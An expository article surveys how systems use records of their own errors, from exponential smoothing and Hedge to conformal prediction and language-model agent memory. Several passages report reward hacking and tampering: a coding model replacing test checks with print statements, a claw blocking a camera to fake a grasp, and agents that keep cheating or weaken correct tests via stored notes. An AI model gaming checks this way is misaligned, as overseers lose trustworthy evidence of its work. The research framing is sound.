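# Should AI systems condition their next decisions on a running record of their own mistakes?

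## What an error record is and where it enters a system

An error record is a stored history of a system's mistakes that is available when the system makes its next decision. Such records are common. A stockroom's forecasting formula, for example, uses its last error to adjust its next forecast. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or searching the web, and reads the results. Its failed attempts are usually still in the model's input when it chooses again. There are reasonable cases both for and against having AI systems work this way.

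The argument for using such a record is that a system with no access to its mistakes tends to repeat them. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, note that an agent may recover from a mistake in one session and be just as likely to make it in the next. They had agents draw a lesson from each failure, store it and try again. Success on GAIA, a set of 165 research and general-assistant tasks, rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Three independent tries with nothing stored gained 10.9 points, so not all of the gain came from the lessons.

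The argument against conditioning decisions on a record of mistakes is that the record can itself do harm. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, stopped an agent partway through simulated household tasks and inserted failed actions, with their error messages, into its history without changing the simulated house. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than after neutral insertions of the same length. Records can also lead agents into bad habits. Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that notes from legitimate repairs of out-of-date software tests led agents to weaken correct tests later on. In the game experiments of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents with a lasting memory tended to keep cheating once they had started.

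### The loop

Suppose a bakery's forecasting program predicts that customers will want 100 loaves tomorrow. That prediction is the decision. The next day customers ask for 110, which is the outcome. The program compares the two and finds that its prediction was 10 loaves too low. This comparison is the error signal, the single piece of feedback that the program adds to its error record after a decision. That evening, it makes a new prediction with the updated record available.

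An error signal can be a number, a single bit or a correction. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), a study from a company that builds memory software for agents, tested the last two on a simulated bank's customer-service agent. The single bit recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly. With the correction, the agent also received the right sequence of actions after it failed. In an ordinary business, the bit might come from a customer confirming that the problem is solved, and the correction from an expert's answer on a closed ticket. Both are external feedback, meaning they come from outside the model. A model can instead judge its own work, which is cheaper, but whatever caused the mistake may also keep the model from noticing it.

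An agent's record can also be wrong about what happened, and how well an agent that relies on it performs depends on whether it is accurate. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had just written a change to a database. The experiment separately varied whether the receipt in the agent's history reported success and whether the database contained the change. When the change was missing, a receipt reporting success lowered the agent's success rate on the whole task from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, the same receipt raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

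### The simplest case: exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is a forecasting method that runs the whole loop in one line of arithmetic:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast)

The term in brackets is the error signal, and α is the fraction of the error to correct, between 0 and 1. With a forecast of 100, an outcome of 110 and α = 0.3, the next forecast is 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 103. If demand stays at 110, the next two forecasts are 105.1 and 106.57. Each daily update closes 30% of the remaining gap, so after ten days the gap is less than a third of a loaf.

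Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert G. Brown, a US Navy analyst who in 1944 was tracking submarines so that destroyers could aim their depth charges. Brown's model ran on a mechanical computing device. In the 1950s the Navy adopted the method for forecasting demand for spare parts, largely because it needed less stored data than a moving average. Adding up the daily adjustments shows that the current forecast equals the first forecast plus α times the sum of every error since. The program can therefore store one number that reflects all the errors and discard the individual ones.

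OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a page of an online forecasting textbook, shows that the same formula can also be written as a weighted average, α × outcome + (1 − α) × old forecast. With α = 0.3, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147, so the weights shrink with age but never reach zero.

The hard part is choosing α. At α = 0 the forecast never changes, and at α = 1 it copies the last outcome. Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives a usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3 and warns that correcting for the entire error makes the model overreact to random variation. Suppose the bakery's demand alternates between 110 and 90. A forecast fixed at 100 misses by 10 loaves every day. With α = 1 the program predicts 110 before each day of 90 and 90 before each day of 110, so it misses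 by 20. With α = 0.3 its misses settle at just under 12. The fixed forecast does best here, but if demand rose permanently, never correcting the forecast would be the worst choice. Even a formula this simple improves by using its past errors only when they help predict what comes next.

### Four places where a record can enter

Exponential smoothing is a fixed update rule, which is a formula set in advance that uses the latest error signal to change a setting for the next decision. The error signal can be cruder than a number of loaves. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a rule that uses only hits and misses, and widens a range of predicted answers after the true answer falls outside it.

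A record can also enter a system through a score computed over the whole record. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of weather forecasting to explain calibration, the property that events given probability p happen with frequency p. Suppose a forecaster has announced a 70% chance of rain on twenty days and it rained on twelve. The observed frequency is 60%, a gap of 10 points. A common score, the expected calibration error, averages such gaps over all the probabilities the forecaster has used, weighting each by how often it was used. Whether a rainy day after a 70% forecast improves or worsens the score depends on what happened on the other days with that forecast.

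In language-model agents, the record usually enters through the context, the text a model reads before producing its next output, including its own earlier outputs. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, every call starts from scratch and the context is the only information the model has beyond its training. An agent appears to remember what it did a minute ago because the surrounding software keeps showing it a growing transcript. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes this as

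C_{t+1} = C_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

where C_t is the context at step t, a_t is the action the model wrote, o_t is what came back, and ⊕ means "append". Say an agent asks a calendar tool for the meetings on "3rd of May" and the tool accepts only dates written as 2026-05-03. The tool returns an error message. The software adds both the faulty request and the error message to the transcript, then asks the model to continue. The calendar has not changed at all, but the model now faces a different text. The full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on a task is its trajectory, and in most agents the context holds all of the trajectory so far, failures included.

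The transcript normally disappears when the session ends, so an agent needs a separate memory to carry anything from one task to the next. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built one that stores lessons, meaning rules or advice that an agent has drawn from past attempts. After each task, a language model judges without an answer key whether the attempt succeeded. The system then writes a few short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. When a new task arrives, the system finds the items from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the model's instructions. On a set of web-browsing tasks, this raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, from 40.5% to 48.8%. Unlike a single transcript, this kind of memory raises the problem of deciding where a lesson applies. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026)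 gives the example of a repair rule that an agent learned from boundary-condition bugs later appearing in its instructions for sorting tasks.

### Training and adaptation within the context

Transcripts and stored lessons do not change the model itself. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and on the context it reads. Training on a mistake changes the weights, so the effect lasts into every later session. However, Tablan and colleagues note that training requires infrastructure, may make the model lose older skills, and calls for a new round of safety evaluation after every update. Adding a lesson to the context changes only the text the model reads. This works immediately and needs no access to the weights, but the lesson takes up limited space and, as Kansal and colleagues point out, is lost by default when a new session starts.

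Some methods fall between putting lessons in the context and training them into the model's weights. A text file of lessons lasts across sessions but still works through the context. Kansal and colleagues trained a small add-on for each lesson, equal to about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and left the original weights frozen. On GAIA, this scored 10.3 points higher than putting the same kind of reflection into the context. Loading the wrong add-on for a task made the agent perform worse than it had with none, so a system that stores lessons in weights still has to choose when to use each one.

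### Policy, reward and two ways of earning the wrong reward

A system's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. For example, a household robot's policy might be to carry a mug to the sink whenever it sees one on the table. Training changes the mapping itself, while a longer context changes the input to it.

Reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the system actually receives.

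Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured objective while failing the intended one. If the robot is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, it can push everything under the tables. Dharna and colleagues also describe a real case in which an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely without finishing the race, and scored on average 20% more than human players.

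Reward tampering is a form of reward hacking in which a system alters the process that produces or records its reward. The robot would be tampering if it put a cloth over the camera that counts the clutter. The boat was not tampering, because the game still counted points as programmed. A coding model can tamper by rewriting the tests that grade it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that replaced the checks in a test with print statements, so that the test passed whatever the code did. The experimenters had given the model permission to edit the test, so the case demonstrates the behaviour but does not show how often it would occur elsewhere.

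The line between the two is not always clear. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to hover in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which made it look as if it had a grip. This altered the judges' information about the scene without changing any scoring code, and Everitt and colleagues count inappropriate influence on that information as tampering too.

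### Reading a record and earning reward on it

Whether a system reads its error record is separate from whether its reward depends on that record. Exponential smoothing reads the record but has no reward. A hospital could create the reverse case by grading a doctor's tumour-risk estimates in one batch, after the doctor has submitted all of them. The doctor never sees the record while making the estimates, but the grade depends on it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that some grading formulas would give even this doctor a reason to misreport an estimate.

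Some systems use errors both in the context and in training. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained read their failed tool calls in the context, as most agents do. Their training also combined a reward for the share of calls that ran without an error with a reward for completing the task. The task reward matters because an agent could raise its share of error-free calls just by making fewer and easier ones.

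A system that only reads its error record can be misled by it but gains nothing from how the record looks. If a system's reward depends on the record, the system can gain by making fewer mistakes and, in some cases, by changing the error signal that goes into the record.

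## Learning rules that adjust after each recorded loss

When the bakery's demand alternates between 110 and 90, exponential smoothing does worse than a forecast that never changes. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies rules that are guaranteed not to do much worse than a fixed choice. The learner makes one decision per round, receives a loss (here a number from 0 to 1) and adjusts before the next round. The guarantee doesn't require the future to resemble the past. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives spam filtering as an example, because spammers keep changing their messages to get past the filter.

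No rule can promise few errors in such a setting, so the guarantee is about regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed option in hindsight. A learner that loses 300 over a year when the best single option would have lost 280 has a regret of 20. A learner can have low regret and still make bad decisions if all the options are bad. Low regret also doesn't ensure that a range of predicted answers contains the correct one as often as intended, as Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) show in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*.

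### The perceptron

The perceptron is a classic rule for sorting items into two classes, and it changes only after a mistake. A perceptron spam filter turns each email into a list of numbers x, such as word counts, and keeps a weight for each word. It multiplies counts by weights, adds up the results and blocks the email if the sum is positive. After a mistake it applies

w ← w + y·x

where w is the list of weights and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. If "free" appears twice in a spam email that the filter let through, the weight of "free" rises by 2.

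*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) explains that a mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of mistakes over a sequence of examples. Suppose a fixed set of weights separates the two classes perfectly, every example lies at least a distance γ from the boundary, and no example is longer than R. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether an email filter processes a thousand emails or a billion. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that if no weights separate the classes perfectly, the bound also grows with the loss of the best fixed weights.

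### Hedge

Hedge, also known as exponential weights, chooses among a list of options. In the version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), every option starts with a weight of 1. After each round the rule updates all the weights:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The learning rate η sets how much each loss counts. In the next round the learner picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its weight. An option's weight depends only on its total loss so far, so the learner can discard the individual losses, as in exponential smoothing.

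Suppose the bakery has three forecasting formulas and picks one each morning. In the evening it knows the demand, so it can calculate each formula's loss, including the losses of the two it did not use. With η = 1, the first two days might go as follows.

| Formula | Loss on day 1 | Weight after day 1 | Chance of use on day 2 | Loss on day 2 | Weight after day 2 | Chance of use on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
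| A | 0 | 1.000 | 51% | 1 | 0.368 | 31% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.607 | 31% | 0 | 0.607 | 51% |
| C | 1 | 0.368 | 19% | 0.5 | 0.223 | 19% |

The program's expected loss is 0.50 on the first day, when all three formulas are equally likely to be chosen, and 0.60 on the second, when it favours A and A fails. Its total expected loss is 1.10. Formula B lost 0.5 over the two days, so the regret is the difference, 0.60.

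The standard guarantee, which Chernov (2010) proves in a more general form in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, comes from following the total weight of all N options. If the learner's expected loss in a round is m, the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηm + η²/8) times its previous value. After T rounds, with L the learner's total expected loss, the total weight is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best option, which is e^(−ηL*) if that option lost L* in total. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

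L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad options. A large η makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 cuts an option's weight by about 4%. The regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. Four times as many rounds would halve the per-round bound.

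In the worst case, hardly any improvement is possible. The 2025 textbook considers N options that each lose 0 or 1 in every round, depending on a coin flip. Over T rounds, any learner expects to lose T/2, but the luckiest of many options loses less, and for large N and T the expected difference approaches the same √(T ln N / 2).

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof allows any pattern of losses, but it assumes that the learner's choices do not affect the losses, that the record is correct, and that the learner sees the loss of every option, including those it did not pick.

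The assumption that the learner sees every loss is the easiest to relax. A doctor learns how a patient responds to the chosen treatment but not how the patient would have responded to another. EXP3, a variant of Hedge, divides the observed loss by the probability of having picked that option and enters zero for the others. If the learner picks an option 10% of the time and it always loses 0.5, EXP3 enters 5 in about one round in ten and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.5. These estimates are noisy, and in the 2025 textbook's analysis the noise multiplies the regret bound by √N. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the textbook's bound rises from about 215 to 679, though this bound is looser than Chernov's.

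### When the record is false

Incorrect entries do more damage. In each round, take the largest gap between the recorded and the true loss of any option, and let C be the sum of these gaps. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, use a short argument that amounts to two lines:

learner's true loss ≤ learner's recorded loss + C

best option's true loss ≥ lowest recorded loss of any option − C

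Subtracting the second line from the first shows that true regret exceeds recorded regret by at most 2C. If 20 of the 10,000 rounds contain an entry wrong by a full point, the bound rises from 107 to 147.

Some added regret is unavoidable when the record is corrupted. Amir and colleagues imagine two options, one always right and one always wrong, and a record that shows zero loss for both during the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell the options apart in those rounds and loses at least C/2 on average. The added regret is lower if the adversary changes the losses themselves, so that the learner incurs the losses the record shows. Ito (2021) proved in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* that it then grows only with the square root of C, provided the losses are otherwise random and one option is clearly best.

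A learner can therefore tolerate occasional false entries when its choices are limited to a fixed range, but they are more dangerous when it sets a number that can grow without limit. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) reversed the error signal in 20 of 400 rounds, and a standard algorithm moved exponentially far from the correct value. Their remedy caps the size of each signal and penalises large settings. It keeps regret at the same order of magnitude as with no false rounds, provided that no more than about √T of the T rounds are false, or 100 in 10,000. The learner also never does much worse than a default setting chosen in advance, however false the record. To use this version, though, the designer must know beforehand how large a true signal can be and how much corruption to expect.

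Recording errors that consistently favour one option are much worse. Suppose one of the ten options errs in half of all rounds, but a fault in the logging software always records its loss as zero. The other nine err in 10% of rounds, and the log records their losses correctly. Hedge never reduces the faulty option's weight, while the other weights keep shrinking. By round 2,000 it picks the faulty option more than 99% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds the learner's true loss is about 4,800, compared with 1,000 for any of the other options, so its true regret is about 3,800. Its recorded regret is only about 54, which is within the bound of 107.

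The 2C argument still holds here, but the bound it gives is useless. The record is wrong by a full point in half the rounds, so C is 5,000 and the bound on true regret is 10,107, which is more than the 10,000 a learner would lose by taking the maximum loss in every round. More rounds do not help, because C grows in proportion to T. By contrast, a fault that added the same amount to every option's loss would not change Hedge's choices, because all the weights would shrink by the same factor.

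Researchers have also studied errors that depend on what the learner does. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers an adversary that sees the learner's choice before altering the observed reward, while regret is calculated from the true rewards. The learner knows in advance a limit on the total corruption. The bakery in the example could not supply this limit because nobody there knows about the logging fault.

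### When a choice changes later losses

Even an accurate record can mislead a learner whose choices affect later losses. Suppose the bakery bakes either a small batch or a large one each day. A small batch wastes less bread, so the day's loss is 0.1 instead of 0.2. But customers who find the shelves empty stay away the next day, and that day's loss is 1 whatever the bakery bakes. Over 1,000 days, the total loss is 200 if the bakery always bakes large batches and about 999 if it always bakes small ones.

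Ordinary regret ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Always baking small batches has no regret, because a large batch would also have lost 1 on nearly every day. Always baking large batches has a regret of 100, because a small batch would have lost 0.1 less each day.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, trace the problem to the comparison that ordinary regret makes. It keeps the learner's actual history and swaps only the current choice. A learner can therefore achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner with what would have happened if it had made the same choice from the start:

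policy regret = Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here f_t is the loss in round t, which depends on all the choices so far, the x's are the learner's choices, and y is a single option repeated in every round. Always baking small batches has a policy regret of about 799.

No rule can keep policy regret low in every environment, because a single bad first choice might raise the loss in every later round. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can keep it low if only the last few choices affect the loss. The learner keeps each choice for a stretch of rounds and records the average loss as one entry. If the bakery holds each choice for ten days, the average loss is at least 0.91 for small batches and at most 0.28 for large ones, so the better policy now has the lower recorded loss. This method slows learning. With a fixed list of options, and seeing only the loss of the chosen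 one, their regret bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that opponents' behaviour depends only on the learner's most recent policies.

The bakery's choice resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which two players who minimise ordinary regret end up never cooperating and earn 0.2 each per round. If both start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, they earn 0.6 each, although their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues propose a measure of regret that accounts for the opponent's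 reactions, and the copying strategy has low regret by that measure. They prove that no learner can keep this kind of regret low without restrictions on how players respond to past moves.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Forecasts can affect later losses too. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the customer defaults, the record is correct, but the bank helped to cause the outcome. They measure a model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that arise once the model is in use:

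PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, ℓ for the loss, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using those settings.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest batch. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, with particular numbers filled in, an event has probability 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). A forecast of 70% produces a frequency of 74%. Retraining moves the forecast to 74%, which produces 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where forecast and frequency agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Retraining is sure to reach one if the loss is smooth and curves sharply enough around its minimum, and the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining can go on forever. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half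 and 0 otherwise, the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0.

A stable model can still be a bad one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data such a model produces never give a reason to change it. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), retraining leads to the worst model available. With one choice of numbers, the first retraining lowers the loss on the existing data from −0.25 to −0.28, but the loss rises to −0.14 once the new model is in use. The people in the record may also react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

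Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to achieve a low performative risk. It can learn, by fitting the data as they are, or steer, by shifting the data towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In the example with the 75% forecast, the average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the event's frequency only to 77%, so it is less accurate as a probability. But its average squared error is 0.183, because an event with a frequency of 77% is more predictable than one at 75%. Retraining does not find the 83% forecast, since it treats the latest data as fixed, but a system that tried many forecasts and kept whichever scored best would find it.

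## Prediction sets that widen after a miss

The bakery's program predicts a single number, with no indication of how far off it might be. A prediction set, such as "between 86 and 114 loaves", is a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a stated frequency, say 90%. Miscoverage is the share of rounds in which the true answer falls outside the set, so the target miscoverage here is 10%. Conformal prediction methods build such sets around the forecasts of any existing program, using a record of that program's errors.

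Suppose the bakery has stored the sizes of 99 past errors, and the 90th smallest is 14 loaves. If the forecast for tomorrow is 100, the set runs from 86 to 114. It contains tomorrow's demand if tomorrow's error ranks among the 90 smallest of all 100 errors. If every rank is equally likely, the chance of that is 90%.

The ranks are equally likely if the days are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 days was equally likely. The forecasts don't have to be accurate, because larger errors lead to wider sets. But the days stop being exchangeable when conditions change. If a rival opens next door and the forecasts start missing by 30 loaves, a set based on the old errors will miss far more than 10% of the time.

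### Adaptive conformal inference

The method that Gibbs and Candès proposed for changing conditions, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the set after every round:

next level = current level + γ × (α − err)

Here err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the target miscoverage, and γ is the step size. The level is the share of past errors that the set leaves out, so lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 widens the set to cover 95% of past errors instead of 90%.

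With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss. If the program starts at a level of 0.1 and misses 23 times in a row, the level falls below 0 and the set contains every possible answer. If the level rises above 1, the set is empty.

The proof that miscoverage approaches the target whatever the data look like relies on these two extremes. When the level is below 0, the set contains everything, so the next round is a hit and the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

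The other half of the proof adds up the steps. If the level starts at α₁ and the program misses M times in T rounds, then

final level = α₁ + γ × (αT − M)

Rearranging gives

M/T − α = (α₁ − final level) / (γT)

The left side is the gap between actual and target miscoverage. The difference between the first and last levels on the right side is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ for any number of rounds T, so the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

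With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the gap is at most 181/T. This bound is weak after 1,000 rounds, when it allows a gap of 18 percentage points, but useful after 100,000, when it allows 0.18 points. Most of the gap it allows is toward too few misses. The level can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting point, so the program can exceed its target by at most 21 misses. After 1,000 rounds, miscoverage is therefore between 0 and 12.1%.

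The rule is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method with low regret, but its coverage guarantee comes from the level staying within bounds. The guarantee applies only to average coverage over all rounds, so a program can meet it while missing often during a crisis and rarely in quiet periods.

### Tests on stocks and an election

Gibbs and Candès tested how the rule behaves over shorter periods by using it to predict the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's percentage change. Every day they refitted a standard financial model to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and built a 90% set around its forecast. They compared the adaptive rule's coverage over windows of 500 trading days with that of a rule that kept the level at 0.1.

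On the four stocks that Gibbs and Candès present in detail, the fixed rule's coverage strayed far from 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the rule failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each round independently had a 10% chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès chose these four stocks out of 12 because the fixed rule clearly failed on them, so the comparison does not show how often a fixed rule fails. The adaptive rule performed well in all the cases they examined.

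The result also depended on how they measured error. They divided each error by the predicted volatility, so errors in calm and turbulent periods were comparable. Without this step, the adaptive rule's coverage fluctuated much more.

In another test, they predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering about 3,000 counties from east to west by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed rule's coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive rule's stayed near 90%.

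### Conformal PID control

A larger step size makes the rule react faster, but it can also produce useless sets. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) tested this on Amazon's share price. With γ = 0.005, coverage oscillated around 90%. With γ = 0.1, it stayed very close to 90%, but the rule often returned infinite sets. At that step size, two misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.08.

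Their alternative borrows from PID controllers, which engineers use to hold a quantity such as an oven's temperature at a chosen value. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Instead of adjusting a level, the method directly adjusts the width of the set:

next half-width = base + η × (err − α) + r(sum of all err − α so far)

In the simplest version, the base is the current half-width and the last term is zero. This leaves the proportional term, which responds to the latest hit or miss. If η is 2 loaves, a miss widens the bakery's range by 1.8 loaves on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.2. The range never becomes infinite, and miscoverage still approaches the target as long as the forecasting errors have an upper limit, even if that limit is unknown.

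The integral term responds to accumulated error. If the bakery has had 30 misses in 200 days instead of the intended 20, the accumulated error is 10. The proportional rule already depends on this sum, because its daily adjustments add up to η times the sum, as in exponential smoothing. But the proportional rule always corrects by the same number of loaves per miss. If the errors grew by 5 loaves a day, a range that widened by 1.8 loaves a day would miss every time.

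This is why the function r has to saturate, meaning it reaches its maximum once the accumulated error passes a limit. The maximum is large enough to guarantee a hit, and can be infinite. The limit can increase over time, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the excess misses shrink toward zero as a share of all rounds. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tangent function, which makes small corrections when the accumulated error is small and rises to infinity near the limit. The guarantee then holds even if errors can grow without bound, though an infinite set is again possible as a last resort.

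Accumulated error can also be a poor guide to recent performance. In predictions of Google's share price, the integral term kept coverage steady for most of the period, but coverage began to oscillate towards the end. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to summing errors over the entire history, because coverage can be on target overall when recent coverage is not. They suggest summing only recent errors.

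The full method replaces the derivative term with a second model that forecasts the size of the next error, and this forecast becomes the base. One test adjusted the four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California that were used in official US communications. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the original 80% ranges missed eight times and the adjusted ranges missed three times. The second model had data from all 50 states, many of which had the wave at about the same time, so errors elsewhere helped it anticipate errors in California. When errors have no predictable pattern, however, forecasting them only adds noise. A generic error-forecasting model made coverage less stable in some of the Amazon tests.

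### Choosing the step size and updating old errors

The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of adaptive conformal inference side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. Their method, DtACI, weights the copies much as Hedge does and uses the weighted average of their levels. It penalizes each copy by how far its level was from the one that would have only just included the true answer. With a 90% target, the penalty per unit of distance is nine times as large when the set was too narrow as when it was too wide. Recent rounds have more influence on the weights. The tradeoff for this flexibility is that long-run miscoverage can end up slightly off target, although the difference was negligible in their tests.

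Hits and misses alone do not show which settings are best. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, ran 343 PID controllers with different settings on the same simulated forecasts. All covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes, but their ranges differed in width. A controller with settings chosen in advance averaged a width of 0.360, while a method that continually reweighted the controllers by both width and misses averaged 0.352. The narrowest controller with at least 90% coverage averaged 0.348, but they could identify it only in hindsight.

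The ranges may also be wider than necessary because the stored errors are out of date. If the bakery has since retrained its forecasting model, last month's errors describe a model it no longer uses. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recalculate the past errors with the current model each time new data arrive. Their ranges were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. This is practical only for certain types of model, in which a shortcut gives the errors without retraining from scratch.

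### From prediction sets to actions

A robot crossing a busy square doesn't need a prediction set for every pedestrian, only for those it might run into. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore skip the sets and adjust the robot's behaviour directly:

next λ = current λ + η × (ε − loss)

The setting λ controls how boldly the robot acts. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the last action turned out, and ε is the average loss the designer will accept. A loss above ε makes the robot more cautious.

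The proof adds up the steps in the same way as before, but it needs an extra assumption. A program that predicts sets always has a safe option, because it can return the set of all answers. A robot may have no safe option, and even a very cautious one may need several steps to change course. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that behaviour is "eventually safe": if λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε. As long as λ does not start too far below λ_safe, then after t steps, with t at least K,

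average loss ≤ ε + ((starting λ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

For example, if λ starts 1 above the safe value, η = 0.1 and K = 10, the average loss after 1,000 steps is at most ε + 0.02. Whether a safe value exists depends on the robot and its surroundings, not on the error record.

They tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a junction, using the recorded paths of real pedestrians. The robot reached its goal faster than it did with a planner based on adaptive conformal inference at every learning rate tested, and it avoided collisions unless the learning rate was too low for it to react in time. It was meant to stay at least two metres from the nearest person on average, but it could meet that target and still hit someone if it kept further away at other times. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) combines the same update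 with control barrier functions, which restrict a robot to actions that should keep it out of danger, so that several robots can avoid one another.

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use adaptive conformal inference to decide when a robot should switch from its usual policy to a cautious backup policy. A learned function estimates how safe each action is, and a program called a safety filter makes the switch when the next action looks dangerous. After the action, their method, ACoFi, compares the estimate with a revised one that takes the next camera image into account. If the original estimates are too optimistic too often, the filter requires a larger safety margin.

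In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the car spent an average of 287.2 steps in unsafe states with no filter, 140.1 with a fixed safety margin, and 19.9 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. It reached an average of 5.92, 1.16 and 0.80 goals respectively, so most of the drop in goals came from having a filter at all. However, the learned safety function itself classified states as unsafe, so the unsafe-step figures are not counts of collisions.

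Relying on the learned function also weakens the error signal. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested ACoFi on a simulated car that entered a slippery area and began to move 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. Both estimates ACoFi compared came from a function trained on the same faulty model of the car's movement, so they could match and still be wrong.

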